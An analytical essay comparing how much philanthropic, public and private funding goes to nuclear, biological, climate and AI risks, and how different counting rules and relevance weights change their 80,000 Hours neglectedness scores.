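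MacArthur's reasons affect how to interpret the gap. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the foundation's board saw significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference. But the board no longer saw a way to reach its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. That is evidence that this goal was out of reach, but it doesn't show that the field had run out of useful projects.

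The MacArthur Foundation's final nuclear security grants show how a funder's exit can distort annual figures. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that 28 organisations received $21.3 million, two-thirds of the money set aside for closing the programme. A database that recorded the full amount in the year of the award would show a surge in funding just as the largest funder was leaving.

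One public series shows a steeper fall. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, quotes Peace and Security Funding Map totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. MacArthur's departure can't explain all of the fall, because most of it came before the foundation had finished spending. Late reporting and the timing of large grants may explain some of it. The database also has some odd entries, such as a grant from a former US government agency for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland, which was at one point the largest listed under nuclear issues.

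The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation in New York, is now the largest philanthropic funder. It has awarded more than $160 million over four decades, an average of about $4 million a year before adjusting for inflation. It also leads a group of funders that announced about $10 million in commitments in April 2025. It is unclear from the announcement how much of the money is new or how many years it covers. Until somebody publishes a complete total for 2025 or 2026, $30–35 million is the most reasonable figure to use.

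### Public programmes against nuclear risk

The largest public programme belongs to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads but has a separate account for stopping others from getting nuclear weapons and materials. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts this non-proliferation account at $2.367 billion for the 2026 financial year and the request for 2027 at $2.390 billion. The 2026 figure is safer to use because Congress has already approved it. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027 would give the NNSA as a whole 17% less than it requested.

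An analyst who followed only the account's total, which looks stable, would miss a change in what it funds. The 2027 request cuts non-proliferation programmes by $194 million, or 10%, and adds $154 million, or 29%, for counterterrorism and emergency response.

The account also pays for work on very different dangers. It helps hospitals replace blood irradiators that contain radioactive caesium, which could be used in a dirty bomb, and it sends emergency teams to events such as the World Cup. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* also lists roughly 10,000 technical reviews of export licences and the production of fuel for advanced reactors. Much of this is useful, but a dirty bomb can't cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

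If the estimate of scale covers only war between nuclear-armed states, the most relevant spending is $212 million for the arms control programme and $809 million for research on detecting nuclear tests and weapons production, together 43% of the account. Even that share may be too high, because some of this work aims to stop new countries from getting the bomb. But fewer nuclear-armed states also means fewer possible nuclear wars, so a weight of zero for the rest of the account would be too low.

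The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives total resources of €758.9 million for 2026, but using this figure would overstate the inspection budget more than fourfold. That total includes €187.6 million for activities that don't have funding yet, and much of the rest supports nuclear power, cancer treatment, farming and administration. Verification gets €171.4 million from the regular budget, or about $197 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

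The inspection budget is also losing value to inflation, which a nominal total would not show. Member states agreed to keep the IAEA's regular budget at its 2025 level in euros, without the 3.8% a year that the agency had proposed to cover rising prices. G-77 (2026), speaking for a group of developing countries and China, notes that the draft budget for 2027 again leaves out the adjustment.

Governments add voluntary contributions to the IAEA's regular budget. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that the United States has been a major voluntary contributor for many years, and the Department of Energy lists support for the IAEA among the uses of its non-proliferation account. Adding the voluntary money to the American budget could therefore count some dollars twice. Using only the IAEA's regular budget largely avoids this problem.

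A third body, the CTBTO, monitors the world for nuclear tests and is preparing for a treaty that would ban them all. It has over 300 staff and a budget of $139 million for 2026. Adding that budget to the American account and IAEA verification gives $2.7 billion, and philanthropy hardly changes the sum. The true public total is higher, because this sum omits most other countries' national programmes. Including company spending would barely change the total, since 80,000 Hours doesn't consider companies a major source of funding for nuclear risk reduction.

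The only weighted total available is a rough guess. 80,000 Hours thinks governments spend something like $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but discounts this to $1 billion because most of it goes to counterterrorism and non-proliferation rather than preventing a large nuclear war. Its earlier profile, *Nuclear war*, gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

The $1 billion can't serve as the weighted total here because it is smaller than the public total. 80,000 Hours applied its discount to all government spending, including the dedicated programmes. To keep those programmes at full weight, an analyst would subtract their $2.7 billion from the $10 billion and count only a tenth of the remaining $7.3 billion. That adds $730 million and brings the weighted total to about $3.5 billion. Either method is defensible, but comparing a discounted nuclear total with an undiscounted AI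 total would make nuclear risk look 3.5 times as neglected as it should.

Headcounts have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours divides its $1 billion figure by a salary of $50,000 to get 20,000 people, but the rate in its scoring table, $100,000 per person, would give 10,000. Three of the largest non-governmental organisations in the field have only about 70 staff in total.

### Deterrence as a contested entry

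The NNSA's account for warheads is about ten times the size of its non-proliferation account. Congress approved $20.4 billion for warheads for 2026, and a separate law provided another $3.9 billion, most of which the agency plans to commit in the same year. The 2027 request is $27.4 billion, which is 35% more than the regular 2026 budget, but only 13% more if the extra $3.9 billion counts towards 2026. These figures exclude missiles, bombers and submarines, which the Pentagon buys. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists $1.5 billion in the 2027 request for one new type of cruise missile.

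Whether spending on warheads counts as spending against nuclear risk depends on whether deterrence works. The Department of Energy argues that warheads and non-proliferation programmes "work in concert" to deter attacks. Leaders know that a nuclear strike would probably bring retaliation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On this view, the warheads are direct effort. Counting them would raise the public total from $2.7 billion to $27 billion and make nuclear risk look ten times as crowded.

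Critics reply that deterrence fails if leaders act irrationally, receive false information or believe they can survive a retaliatory strike. A good missile defence could encourage one side to attack first, and so could an imbalance in forces if one side thought it could destroy the other's weapons before they were launched. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%, so it isn't much reassured by the absence of nuclear war since 1945. MacArthur's final grants aimed partly to build a research network that would challenge deterrence theory. The foundation was therefore funding criticism of a policy on which the government was spending billions, and each could have counted the other's money as opposing spending.

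Early-warning systems are disputed for similar reasons. In 1983, the Soviet system falsely detected five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report them because he suspected a false alarm. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a rocket studying the aurora for a submarine-launched missile, and Boris Yeltsin decided not to retaliate. Neither alarm would have happened without warning systems. But a government that expected no warning might keep its weapons in a more dangerous state of readiness, and more reliable systems would give leaders more time and better information. Money spent making these systems more reliable counts as direct effort, but a system that helps leaders launch faster could make a mistake more likely.

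People can also disagree about whether spending reduces a risk or adds to it. 80,000 Hours cites the US decision in early 2023 not to develop a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines as a possible success for risk reduction, because an enemy couldn't tell whether such a missile carried a nuclear warhead. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee voted to authorise more than the NNSA had requested for that missile's warhead. Someone who agrees with 80,000 Hours would count this money as opposing spending, while the committee presumably sees it as deterrence.

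An analyst doesn't have to settle the dispute to estimate neglectedness. Forecasts that put the risk of nuclear war at roughly 0.25–2.5% a year already describe a world with nuclear deterrence. If deterrence works, it has lowered those forecasts and therefore the estimate of scale. Adding warheads to the resource total would also wrongly imply that they use up many opportunities for the next donor. Donors can't buy warheads, and a research group studying false alarms has as many projects to choose from when the warhead budget rises.

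Deterrence spending is also so large that even a small weight would greatly change the public total. A weight of 10% on $24.3 billion would add $2.4 billion and nearly double the total, while a weight of −10% would reduce it to about $0.3 billion. It is therefore best to leave deterrence out of all four totals and state the amount beside them. A government choosing between another warhead and another inspector should instead estimate directly how each would change the risk.

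### Biological risk and the wider health budget

Biological risk is harder to count because one vaccine factory can help against seasonal flu, a laboratory accident and a deliberate attack. Budgets follow agencies and diseases, and rarely separate the worst pandemics from the rest. The relevant spending falls into four broad classes:

- Work on engineered or extreme pandemics includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing protective equipment for essential workers. Coefficient Giving reports more than $150 million for biosecurity in 2026, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $2.6 million in 2025.
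- Biodefence prepares for attacks. For 2024, the US Congress provided about $1 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop emergency drugs and vaccines, and about $825 million for Project BioShield, which helps to buy them.
- Pandemic preparedness includes disease surveillance, laboratories and training. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded about $885 million to poorer countries in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024.
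- General health research is much larger. The US National Institutes of Health alone had about $47 billion in 2024.

Even within one class, relevance varies a lot. Smallpox could cause a terrible pandemic, so a smallpox vaccine is directly relevant to pandemic risk. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so a stockpile of anthrax vaccine protects against an attack but does almost nothing about pandemics. Project BioShield also pays for treatments for radiation sickness, which belong with nuclear risk. BARDA also prepares for natural flu pandemics, so counting all its work as biodefence would overstate the total.

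The public total depends heavily on which biological risks are counted. BARDA, Project BioShield and the Pandemic Fund (about $440 million a year for the last) come to nearly $2.3 billion, and Coefficient's $150 million brings the total for all biological risk to about $2.4 billion. If only a tenth of the public money is relevant to engineered or extreme pandemics (an assumption), the total for those is about $380 million, including all of Coefficient's money. This smaller total should be compared only with the harm from the worst cases, and the $2.4 billion with the harm from all pandemics and biological attacks.

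New programmes could raise both figures. Britain's £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative would add about $74 million a year if spent over three years, but the government's budget headlines include no schedule. Other countries' biodefence spending is also missing, some of it because it is secret.

Most private spending meets ordinary demand. Drug companies develop vaccines because governments and patients buy them, and hospitals buy masks to protect their staff from common infections. DNA manufacturers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, even when no law requires it, are a clearer case of dedicated private effort. They rarely publish the cost of screening, so the private total is incomplete.

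Indirect effort could be as large as everything else combined. Counting the National Institutes of Health at a relevance weight of 1% would add $470 million, more than doubling the $380 million for extreme pandemics. A weight of 5% would add $2.35 billion. No evidence supports either weight, although vaccine designers clearly rely on basic research.

Gregory Lewis's quality-adjusted estimate of about $1 billion falls between the narrow and broad totals. 80,000 Hours notes that its own adjusted figure for nuclear risk is in a similar range. This agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because both are informal guesses. They also aren't fully independent, since 80,000 Hours mentions the match while explaining why its nuclear figure seems reasonable.

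Some spending in biology also works against efforts to reduce risk. Experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily can help vaccine designers, but they can also cause an accident or teach somebody how to build a weapon. Some biodefence research carries the same danger, so it raises a smaller version of the dispute over deterrence.

### Climate philanthropy and climate finance

Climate change has the best data of the three risks. *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving. The range is wide mainly because individual gifts are hard to trace. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts the year's funding at $6 billion, apparently from foundations alone, and reports a 30% rise since 2023.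 If so, individuals gave the remaining $5.7–12.4 billion. Early signs suggest that giving held steady or grew in 2025.

Climate donors spread their money unevenly. More than 70% of the foundation money earmarked for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Foundations gave nearly $80 million for food and agriculture across Africa, up from $30 million the year before.

Total climate finance is over a hundred times larger. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), the annual count by the research group Climate Policy Initiative, found $2.008 trillion in 2024 and projects about $2.06 trillion for 2025. Commercial financial institutions supplied $572 billion of the 2024 total, households $333 billion and other companies $327 billion. Public bodies, including state-owned banks and firms, supplied about $750 billion.

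Most climate finance is commercial investment in clean energy, transport and buildings, which also pays a return or replaces something people would have bought anyway. The count includes the full cost of each investment. If a household buys an electric car for $40,000 instead of a petrol car for $35,000, climate finance rises by $40,000, although the household has paid only $5,000 more to avoid emissions. If the electric car is cheaper, the household has paid nothing extra. Households spent $111 billion on battery electric vehicles in 2024 and $87 billion on small-scale solar power.

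Most of the private money is indirect effort by the test of purpose. Abraham and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the growth in private finance since 2019 to profit-driven investment by companies and financial institutions. Some investors also care about the climate, and subsidies and regulations created much of the market, so giving this money a weight of zero would be wrong. But nobody can say how much of the $1.2 trillion is dedicated private spending. The private total could exceed the public total by anywhere from a small amount to more than $1 trillion.

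The public total needs a similar decision. Public lenders made $296 billion of loans on non-concessional terms, and state-owned companies invest partly to make money. Grants, at $134 billion, and concessional loans, at $51 billion, are a better measure of what the public sector gives up. Their sum, $185 billion, is too high because borrowers should repay the loans, but it also leaves out tax breaks and the risks public lenders take that banks refuse. Adding about $15 billion of philanthropy brings the public total to around $200 billion.

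The weighted total also depends on the relevance weight given to the remaining $1.82 trillion. A weight of 10% adds $182 billion and brings the total to about $380 billion, while a weight of 1% adds $18 billion and brings it to about $218 billion. Climate change therefore has far more resources than the other risks even if commercial investment is weighted at only 1%.

India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* objects to the $2 trillion figure for other reasons. About 85% of the money stayed in the country it came from, and India calculates that only $58.7 billion resembles climate finance under UN agreements, which expect rich countries to support poorer ones. These points matter less for neglectedness than for judging whether rich countries have kept their promises, a question in which India has an interest, because a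 tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever pays to avoid it. India's other main objection, that the figures record commitments instead of money paid out, also matters for neglectedness, as it does with AI safety grants.

Changes in method also make old and new figures hard to compare. The current edition raised the totals for 2019 to 2021 by an average of $50 billion a year, mainly because of how it counts green bonds, and lowered those for 2022 and 2023 by $30 billion. Its estimate of climate finance in 2019, the earliest year it covers, is $1 trillion. The 80,000 Hours profile still gives "over $640 billion", so dividing $2 trillion by that figure would greatly exaggerate growth.

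Falling prices can make spending totals understate progress. The cost of electricity from solar panels fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, so a dollar now buys far more clean power, and progress could continue even if investment stopped growing. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions, while industry gets $29 billion, and farming, forests and fisheries get $21 billion. Even these relatively neglected sectors receive several times the public totals for nuclear or biological risk.

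Fossil fuel investment is the main spending that works against efforts to limit climate change. Menon and Dooley put clean-energy investment at $2.2 trillion in 2025, and Abraham and colleagues say this is roughly twice fossil fuel investment, which would therefore be about $1.1 trillion. The clean-energy figure is higher than all climate finance for the year because the two counts include different things. The effects of fossil fuel investment should be counted in the estimate of the problem's scale, as with research that speeds up dangerous AI capabilities.

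### Extreme warming

Some people worry mainly about extreme warming, such as a rise of 6°C or more, because it might threaten civilisation. Work aimed specifically at this danger includes research on how likely it is, on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and on feeding people after widespread crop failures. ClimateWorks and Abraham et al. sort their totals by categories such as sector and region, not by how much warming a project is meant to prevent, so any figure for spending on extreme warming has to rest on an assumption. If 1% of climate philanthropy went to extreme warming, that would be $117–184 million a year, about as much as Coefficient gives to biosecurity.

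An analyst should compare this small total of $117–184 million only with the harm from extreme warming. The money does little to prevent heatwaves, floods and lost harvests at 2°C or 3°C, so those harms should be compared with the larger totals.

Even the narrow problem of extreme warming gets a lot of indirect effort. A solar farm that replaces a coal plant makes every level of warming less likely, including the most extreme. At a weight of 1%, $2 trillion of climate finance would add $20 billion to the total for extreme warming, more than a hundred times the money dedicated to it. Including this weighted spending makes the problem look crowded, even though it looks neglected when only philanthropic money is counted.

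The more informative total depends on the project. Another attempt to cut emissions competes for opportunities with the whole $2 trillion. A study of how to grow food in a much hotter world doesn't, because ordinary clean-energy investment won't answer its questions, so it makes more sense to use the small dedicated total.

### The entries side by side

The table lists annual amounts. Budgets are more reliable than surveys of donors, and entries that depend on an invented weight or share are the least reliable.

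| Risk | Level | Entry | Amount per year | Year | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Philanthropic | All donors | $30–35 million | About 2023 | Medium; no newer total |
| Nuclear | Public | US non-proliferation account | $2.37 billion | 2026 | High for the amount; mixed aims |
| Nuclear | Public | IAEA verification | $197 million | 2026 | High; depends on exchange rate |
| Nuclear | Public | Test-ban monitoring | $139 million | 2026 | High |
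| Nuclear | Weighted | Other government work, at 10% | $730 million | Undated | Low; a guess times a guess |
| Nuclear | Contested | US warheads | $24.3 billion | 2026 | High for the amount; effect disputed |
| Biological | Philanthropic | Coefficient Giving | Over $150 million | 2026 | Medium; mostly one funder |
| Biological | Public | BARDA and Project BioShield | $1.8 billion | 2024 | Medium; old, with mixed aims |
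| Biological | Public | Pandemic Fund | $440 million | 2023–2024 | Medium; awards, not payments |
| Biological | Weighted | US health research, at 1% | $470 million | 2024 | Low; invented weight |
| Climate | Philanthropic | Foundations and individuals | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 | Medium; individual gifts uncertain |
| Climate | Public | Grants and concessional loans | $185 billion | 2024 | Medium; commitments |
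| Climate | Weighted | Other climate finance, at 10% | $182 billion | 2024 | Low; invented weight |
| Climate | Opposing | Fossil fuel investment | About $1.1 trillion | 2025 | Low; from a rough ratio |
| Extreme warming | Philanthropic | 1% of climate philanthropy | $117–184 million | 2024 | Low; invented share |

Nuclear risk receives the least philanthropic money, followed by biological risk, AI safety and climate change. When public programmes are included, AI safety has the least, with about $670 million for 2025, compared with $2.4 billion for biological risk and $2.7 billion for nuclear risk. If the biological total covers only engineered and extreme pandemics, it falls to roughly $380 million, and AI safety has the second least.

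The choice of year matters most for AI safety, because its funding is growing fastest. Nuclear risk has about four times as much public and philanthropic money as AI safety had in 2025. If AI funders give the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, the ratio falls to 1.4. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty about how much of the American non-proliferation account is relevant to nuclear war.

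## How each counting rule changes the scores

Based on published totals, AI risk's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale falls from 8.1 for 2017 to 3.5 for 2026. Most of that fall comes from growth in funding, and a smaller part from changes in what analysts counted. The counting rule matters much more for nuclear risk, whose score drops by almost four points when an analyst counts government programmes as well as philanthropy, even though actual spending is the same.

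### AI risk from 2017 to 2026

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes the 2017 total of $9.09 million. The base-10 logarithm of that total is 6.96, so the score is 22 − 2 × 6.96 = 8.1. The same formula gives the scores for the other totals.

| Total | Year | What it counts | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.09 million | 2017 | Non-profits, universities and two company laboratories | 6.96 | 8.1 |
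| $111.2 million | 2024 | Grants from a list of named sources | 8.05 | 5.9 |
| $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving alone | 8.55 | 4.9 |
| $566 million | 2025 | Funders on Manifund's list | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| $1.85 billion | 2026 | The same list, mostly forecasts | 9.27 | 3.5 |

An analyst needs at least one funder that reports several years in the same way to separate growth in funding from changes in the counting rule. Coefficient Giving does this, reporting $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. An analyst can use its figures to split the fall in scores since 2024 into steps that each have one cause.

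| Step | Cause | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| $9.09 million (2017) to $111.2 million (2024) | Both | −2.2 |
| $111.2 million to $168 million (both 2024) | Rule | −0.4 |
| $168 million (2024) to $351 million (2025) | Growth | −0.6 |
| $351 million to $566 million (both 2025) | Rule | −0.4 |
| $566 million (2025) to $1.85 billion (2026) | Growth | −1.0 |

Since 2024, growth has lowered the score by 1.7 points, and changes to the counting rule have lowered it by 0.8. The last step is the least certain because it depends on forecasts. Leaving out the Astralis Foundation, for which Manifund has only a 2026 figure, changes that step by 0.05 points.

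The first step probably understates growth because the 2024 tally, unlike the 2017 total, left out company safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the source of the 2024 tally, estimates $32 million a year for the teams at four companies. Adding that brings the 2024 total to $143.2 million and the fall in the score to 2.4 points. Inflation, however, makes growth look larger than it was. If prices rose by a third between 2017 and 2026, inflation would explain about a quarter of a point of the whole fall.

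Over a single year, a change of counting rule can easily affect the score more than real growth in funding does. The 2024 tally lists $63.6 million for Coefficient, while Coefficient's own figure is $168 million. That difference changes the score by 0.8 points, more than the organisation's actual growth over the following year did. A comment on *An overview* has a third total for 2024, a forecast of $189 million, which scores 5.4. The forecast included $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, and would have scored 5.7 without them. More than half of the difference between 5.4 and the later tally's 5.9 therefore came from the counting rule, and the rest came mainly from wrong predictions about what funders would give.

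### Adding governments, companies and adjacent research

The next table starts with philanthropy and adds one kind of spending at a time. Government spending is the $104 million a year for the British, American and European bodies. Company spending is $373 million, or $1 million for each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found. That count dates from March 2026, so the table uses it for both years. Adjacent academic research is $82 million, or $480,000 for each of 171 full-time-equivalent dedicated researchers, a figure taken from the illustration of Leech's method.

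| Level | 2025 total | 2025 score | 2026 total | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | $566 million | 4.5 | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |
| Public: add governments | $670 million | 4.3 | $1.95 billion | 3.4 |
| Private: add companies | $1.04 billion | 4.0 | $2.33 billion | 3.3 |
| Weighted: add adjacent research | $1.13 billion | 3.9 | $2.41 billion | 3.2 |

In the 2025 column, the score falls by 0.6 points from the first rule to the last. At the philanthropic level, it falls by 1.0 from 2025 to 2026. One year of growth therefore changes the score more than the choice among these four rules does. Using a nominal total would reverse that. If all 8,550 academics in the illustration whose work bears on short-term safety were counted fully, the 2025 total would be $5.1 billion and the score would be 2.6.

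Company spending is the weakest of these entries. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 110 staff at AI companies, who would cost $53 million at $480,000 each. With that figure, the private level for 2025 scores 4.3 instead of 4.0. If companies spend $2 billion in 2026, including compute, the private level for that year scores 2.8.

The same lists can be used to check the $104 million figure for government spending. They include 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 10 at its American counterpart, 50 at the EU AI Office and one at a British research agency. These 136 people would cost about $65 million, so the figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

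Scores based on headcount change less with the choice of level. The field has 1,100 people, or 854 without company and government staff, which gives a score of 6.1. Adding government staff lowers the score to 6.0, and adding company staff as well lowers it to 5.9. The total change is 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 for money, because the dollar total prices company staff at $1 million each and uses a larger count of them.

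### How much the relevance weight matters

Leech's method gives a relevant academic a weight of 0.2, but only a tenth of the 8,550 academics in the illustration are relevant, so the average weight is 0.02. The table varies this average from 0 to 0.2. The top value would be right only if all the academics' work on short-term safety also helped with advanced AI. The scores use the formula for staff, with direct effort fixed at 1,100 people.

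| Weight | Academic equivalents | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 171 | 1,271 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 428 | 1,528 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 855 | 1,955 | 5.4 |
| 0.129 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 1,710 | 2,810 | 5.1 |

Indirect effort equals direct effort when the weight is 1,100 ÷ 8,550, or about 0.129. That weight doubles the total, which lowers the score by 0.6 points compared with counting no indirect effort. Since these academics do technical work, one could reasonably compare them only with the field's 600 technical staff, and the two groups' efforts would then be equal at a weight of 0.07.

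The break-even weight is higher when effort is measured in money. At $480,000 each, 8,550 people would cost $4.1 billion, and direct effort at the private level was $1.04 billion in 2025, so the two are equal when those people are given a weight of 0.25. The $1.04 billion would pay for about 2,170 researchers, roughly twice the number in the headcount. An analyst who says that academia contributes as much as the dedicated field should therefore say whether that means people or dollars.

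No published study seems to have tested neglectedness scores systematically against different counting rules. *An overview* comes closest, with an estimate of the monetary value of academia's contribution to AI safety. The estimate ranges from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million, counting others too. Scored alone, those bounds are 4.9 points apart. When each is added to the $111.2 million tally, the resulting scores differ by only 0.4 points. A very uncertain entry has little effect on the score if it is small compared with the rest of the total, so it makes sense to check an entry's size before spending weeks deciding how to weight it.

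### The four risks at the same four levels

The next table scores all four risks, using the totals from the previous section for the risks other than AI. Biological risk has two rows because Coefficient's biosecurity grants, which make up nearly all of the philanthropic total for that risk, grew from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in 2026. Nobody has a usable private total for nuclear, biological or climate risk, so their private scores repeat the public ones and may be too high. The 80,000 Hours table stops at a score of 0, for $100 billion a year, but the formula gives negative scores for higher spending.

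| Risk | Philanthropic | Public | Private | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Biological, 2025 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Biological, 2026 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| AI, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| AI, 2026 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Climate | 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

Climate change is the least neglected problem at every level. Counting all private climate finance as dedicated effort would lower its private score to about −2.3 and widen the gap between it and the other problems.

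Adding government programmes reverses the order of the other three, because governments supply nearly all the money for nuclear risk but in 2025 added less than a fifth to what philanthropy spent on AI.

In 2026 the reversed order holds only by small margins. The public scores of AI, biological and nuclear risk are within 0.3 points of each other, and at the private level AI is ahead of biological risk by only 0.04. If AI companies spend $2 billion instead of $373 million, AI falls to third place. 80,000 Hours treats even a three-point gap in summed scores as a close call, so the 2026 scores that include government money are too close to rank these three risks by neglectedness.

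Another problem with the weighted column is that its weights differ. It counts 10% of indirect spending for nuclear risk and climate change, 1% for biological risk, and 2% for AI. If the weight were 5% for all four, nuclear risk would score 3.0 and biological risk 2.7 for 2025, so the two would swap places. AI would stay first and climate change last.

The score for biological risk also depends heavily on what counts as work on it. The public total includes only two American biodefence programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts all American biodefence at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, and cites an estimate of about $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Counting only the $27 billion gives a score of 1.1, which would put biological risk third. Counting the $130 billion gives −0.2, almost as low as climate change.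 Counting only the $380 million estimated for engineered and extreme pandemics gives 4.8, which would make them the most neglected problem. These scores span five points, a wider range than in any row of the table.

### A comparison with mismatched rules

A donor comparing nuclear risk with AI might find a total that includes government funding for one and a total that counts only philanthropic funding for the other. The table shows all four combinations for AI in 2025.

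| Nuclear total | AI total | More neglected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Philanthropic | Nuclear | 2.4 |
| Public | Public | AI | 1.2 |
| Public | Philanthropic | AI | 1.4 |
| Philanthropic | Public | Nuclear | 2.6 |

Suppose the donor wants to compare philanthropy but uses the public total for nuclear risk. Nuclear risk should lead by 2.4 points, and instead AI leads by 1.4. The error is 3.8 points, or a factor of 78. For a sense of what this means, 80,000 Hours roughly equates a summed score of 24 with one extra person reducing existential risk by 0.00001%. An error of 3.8 points would turn that into about 0.0008%. (It advises against putting weight on these absolute figures.)

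Using the wrong total for AI does much less harm. It changes the gap by less than 0.2 points, because governments spend so little on AI safety. When time is short, an analyst should first check the problem on which governments or companies spend the most.

Even estimates from the same organisation can be mismatched. *The academic contribution* quotes 80,000 Hours as writing in 2019 that less than $50 million a year went to AI safety "or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks". That figure scores at least 6.6, while 80,000 Hours' later quality-adjusted estimate for biological risk, which also counts some conventional biosecurity, scores 4.0.

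### Why priority can fall by less than the score

A problem's neglectedness score can be lower because the problem received more money or because an analyst counted more of the money it already had. Only added funding is a reason to think the next dollar has become less valuable.

Changing the counting rule for AI in 2025 raises the total from $566 million to $1.13 billion, which lowers the neglectedness score by 0.6 points. The solvability score has to change too, because doubling the new total means adding twice as much money. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the $1.13 billion would solve 1% of the problem, the solvability score is 4. Adding only $566 million to the $1.13 billion would solve 0.59%, which scores 3.5.

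| Total | Neglectedness | Solvability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $566 million | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| $1.13 billion | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

The sum falls by 0.1 points instead of 0.6. If an analyst lowers the neglectedness score for newly counted money but keeps the old solvability score of 3.5, AI looks about half as good a use of money as it is.

Growth from $566 million to $1.85 billion, by contrast, lowers the sum by the full 1.0 points, because under logarithmic returns a doubling solves the same share of the problem as before and solvability doesn't change. New opportunities could offset some of this. Coefficient says that it keeps finding projects it is excited about, that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. This suggests that the field can use the money, but it is weak evidence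 about the value of the next dollar, because Coefficient hasn't published how its marginal grant in 2026 compares with one in 2024. The estimate of scale may also have changed, since Coefficient gives shorter expected timelines to transformative AI as another reason for spending faster.

### A reporting standard

Readers can check or adjust a neglectedness estimate if it includes six pieces of information. The last column shows them for AI risk at the weighted level.

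| Item | What to state | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The harms and kinds of work, matching the estimate of scale | Catastrophic harms from advanced AI; technical and governance work |
| Year | The period, and whether sums are commitments or payments | 2025, mostly commitments; company staff from March 2026 |
| Rule | Which funders and workers count | Philanthropy, three government bodies, four companies, adjacent academics |
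| Weights | Every weight, what it applies to and where it came from | 1 for direct effort; 0.02 for 8,550 academics, from illustrative values |
| Overlaps | What might appear twice, and what the analyst subtracted | Up to $75 million of advised gifts; nothing subtracted |
| Range | Low, central and high totals, with the choices behind them | $0.6 billion, $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion; scores of 4.5, 3.9 and 3.5 |

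The low total uses Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's $409 million, subtracts the $75 million, counts 110 company staff at $480,000 each, and gives adjacent academics no weight. The high total differs from the central total only in the academic weight, which rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Company spending accounts for $320 million of the $535 million gap between the low and central totals, so that gap would narrow most if the companies published their safety budgets.
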